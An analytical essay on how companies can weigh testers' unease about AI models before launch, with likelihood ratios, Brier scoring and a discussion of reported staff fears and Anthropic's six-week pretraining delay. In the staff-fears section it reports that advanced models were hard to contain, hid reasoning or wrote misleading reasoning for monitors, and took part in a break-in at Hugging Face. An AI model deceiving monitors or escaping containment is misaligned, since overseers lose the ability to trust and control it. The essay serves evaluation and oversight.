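A company that delays a launch whenever any tester feels uneasy gives its most anxious tester a veto. With 12 independent testers, each with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, at least one would feel uneasy about roughly 80% of sound models. The manager can mostly avoid this problem by also counting the testers who feel comfortable and comparing each person's unease with their own record. A tester who feels uneasy about 60% of faulty models and 50% of sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so their unease would raise the probability of a fault from 4% to just under 5%. That is enough to justify an interview and perhaps a test, but not a delay.

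Testers might also exaggerate. A person who objects to the product on moral grounds, or wants more time for their own project, has a reason to write 60% when they believe 10%. Asking for a specific exchange and a test that could settle the matter limits what they gain, because a false report usually leads only to a test that finds no problem. This won't stop someone willing to damage their reputation to cause one delay. Managers also have reasons to misreport, and a bonus tied to the launch date is probably more common than a tester's hidden motive.

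Alarm fatigue is harder to avoid. In the example, eight out of nine reports like Mara's would be false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms stop listening. In a 2013 review, Sendelbach and Funk found estimates that between 72% and 99% of alarms from clinical monitors were false. A company can reduce the problem by logging most reports and alerting the manager only when the combined probability crosses a threshold. It still has to run the quick tests. If the tests turn up no problems over many releases, the company should lower the likelihood ratio and run fewer of them.

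The method also gives managers a reason to pick testers who rarely worry. Suppose a manager chooses six people who report unease about 6% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. If all six are comfortable, the probability of a fault falls only from 4% to 3.8%, but the manager can still truthfully write in the launch document that no tester had concerns. Somebody with no stake in the launch should choose the testers before the model is ready, and the company should record any later changes to the list. It should also publish how often the chosen testers reported unease in the past. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the testers were comfortable because the model was sound or because they rarely notice problems. Readers of Anthropic's first staff survey had a similar difficulty, because they couldn't tell a 1% chance from a 40% one.

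### Scoring past reports

All of these replies depend on records of how earlier reports turned out. If testers give percentages, a company can assess them with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is the average, across releases, of the squared difference between the tester's probability of a fault and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none), so lower is better.

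Suppose one of ten releases had a serious fault, and Mara had given that release a 40% chance of one and the other nine 10%. Her score is (0.6² + 9 × 0.1²)/10, or 0.045. A colleague who gave every release 10% scores 0.09, and one who gave every release 50% scores 0.25. Mara thought a fault less likely than not, so her warning sounded wrong at the time, but she scored better than someone who knew only the base rate.

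One person's score will be unreliable for years, because at a base rate of 4% a company sees a serious fault only once in 25 releases. The company can learn faster by pooling the testers' records and scoring predictions of smaller faults too, such as those that need a fix within a month. It could start a new tester with the team's likelihood ratio and adjust it gradually as the tester's own record grows, using a rule fixed in advance.

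A fault that engineers fix because of Mara's warning should count as a 1 in her score, even though users never saw it. The company can't score her warning about a cancelled model unless someone keeps testing the model.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

In the November 2026 article on staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills reported that some insiders thought their companies could find a way to control the unreleased models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The method above helps separate several claims in the article that deserve different weight.

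Some of these accounts describe findings. Sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. If those accounts are accurate, the companies have records that evaluators can examine without having to estimate a likelihood ratio for the sources' unease.

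The number of sources is much weaker evidence. The companies employ thousands of people, so a reporter who looked for worried insiders would probably have found more than two dozen even if the models were no more dangerous than last year's. Some sources may not have been employees. The sources had also read the same public warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and had presumably discussed them with each other, so it would be a mistake to multiply their likelihood ratios. It would be more informative to know what share of the people who had used a particular model were worried about it, and whether that share had risen.

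Several employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. That fear is mostly about how much risk executives would accept. An executive could agree with these employees about the probability of disaster and still release the model, because he or she considers delay worse than they do or counts less of the harm.

The report justifies less drastic responses because the possible harm is so great. The companies could ask everyone who has used each unreleased model to rate it privately, and follow up the answers with tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They would be well placed to run such a survey. The report doesn't identify a particular model to cancel, so the case for stopping all of them has to rest on the findings and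 the stakes.

Withholding a model from the public also wouldn't prevent all the harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. At OpenAI, a model that staff use for everyday work can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. A manager calculating the benefit of a hold should therefore count only the harm that public release would add, unless the hold also restricts use inside the company.

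### A delay that no incident prompted

A week after Mills's report, Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents it as part of a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

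*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident "or a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". He doesn't mention unease among staff, so it would be wrong to cite the delay as a case of a company acting on it. His wording doesn't rule out unease as a reason, since a person can feel that a model is off without believing that an incident has occurred. The delay also concerned a model that Anthropic hadn't yet trained, so nobody could have had a feeling about that model.

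The six-week delay does show that a leading company will give up some of its lead without proof of danger. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In terms of the formula, Anthropic judged that the risk of training with its existing safeguards, multiplied by the harm that better ones would avert, outweighed six weeks of its lead. In the same essay, he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". If a company can accept a six-week delay when nothing has gone wrong, it can presumably accept a few days of testing when an experienced engineer suspects a problem.

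How much the delay achieves is debatable. Lifland estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. But his figure measures only lost time, and Amodei's stated aim was to use the time to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic makes the weights much harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Similarly, holding Mara's model for a week averts harm only if somebody uses the week to look for the fault.
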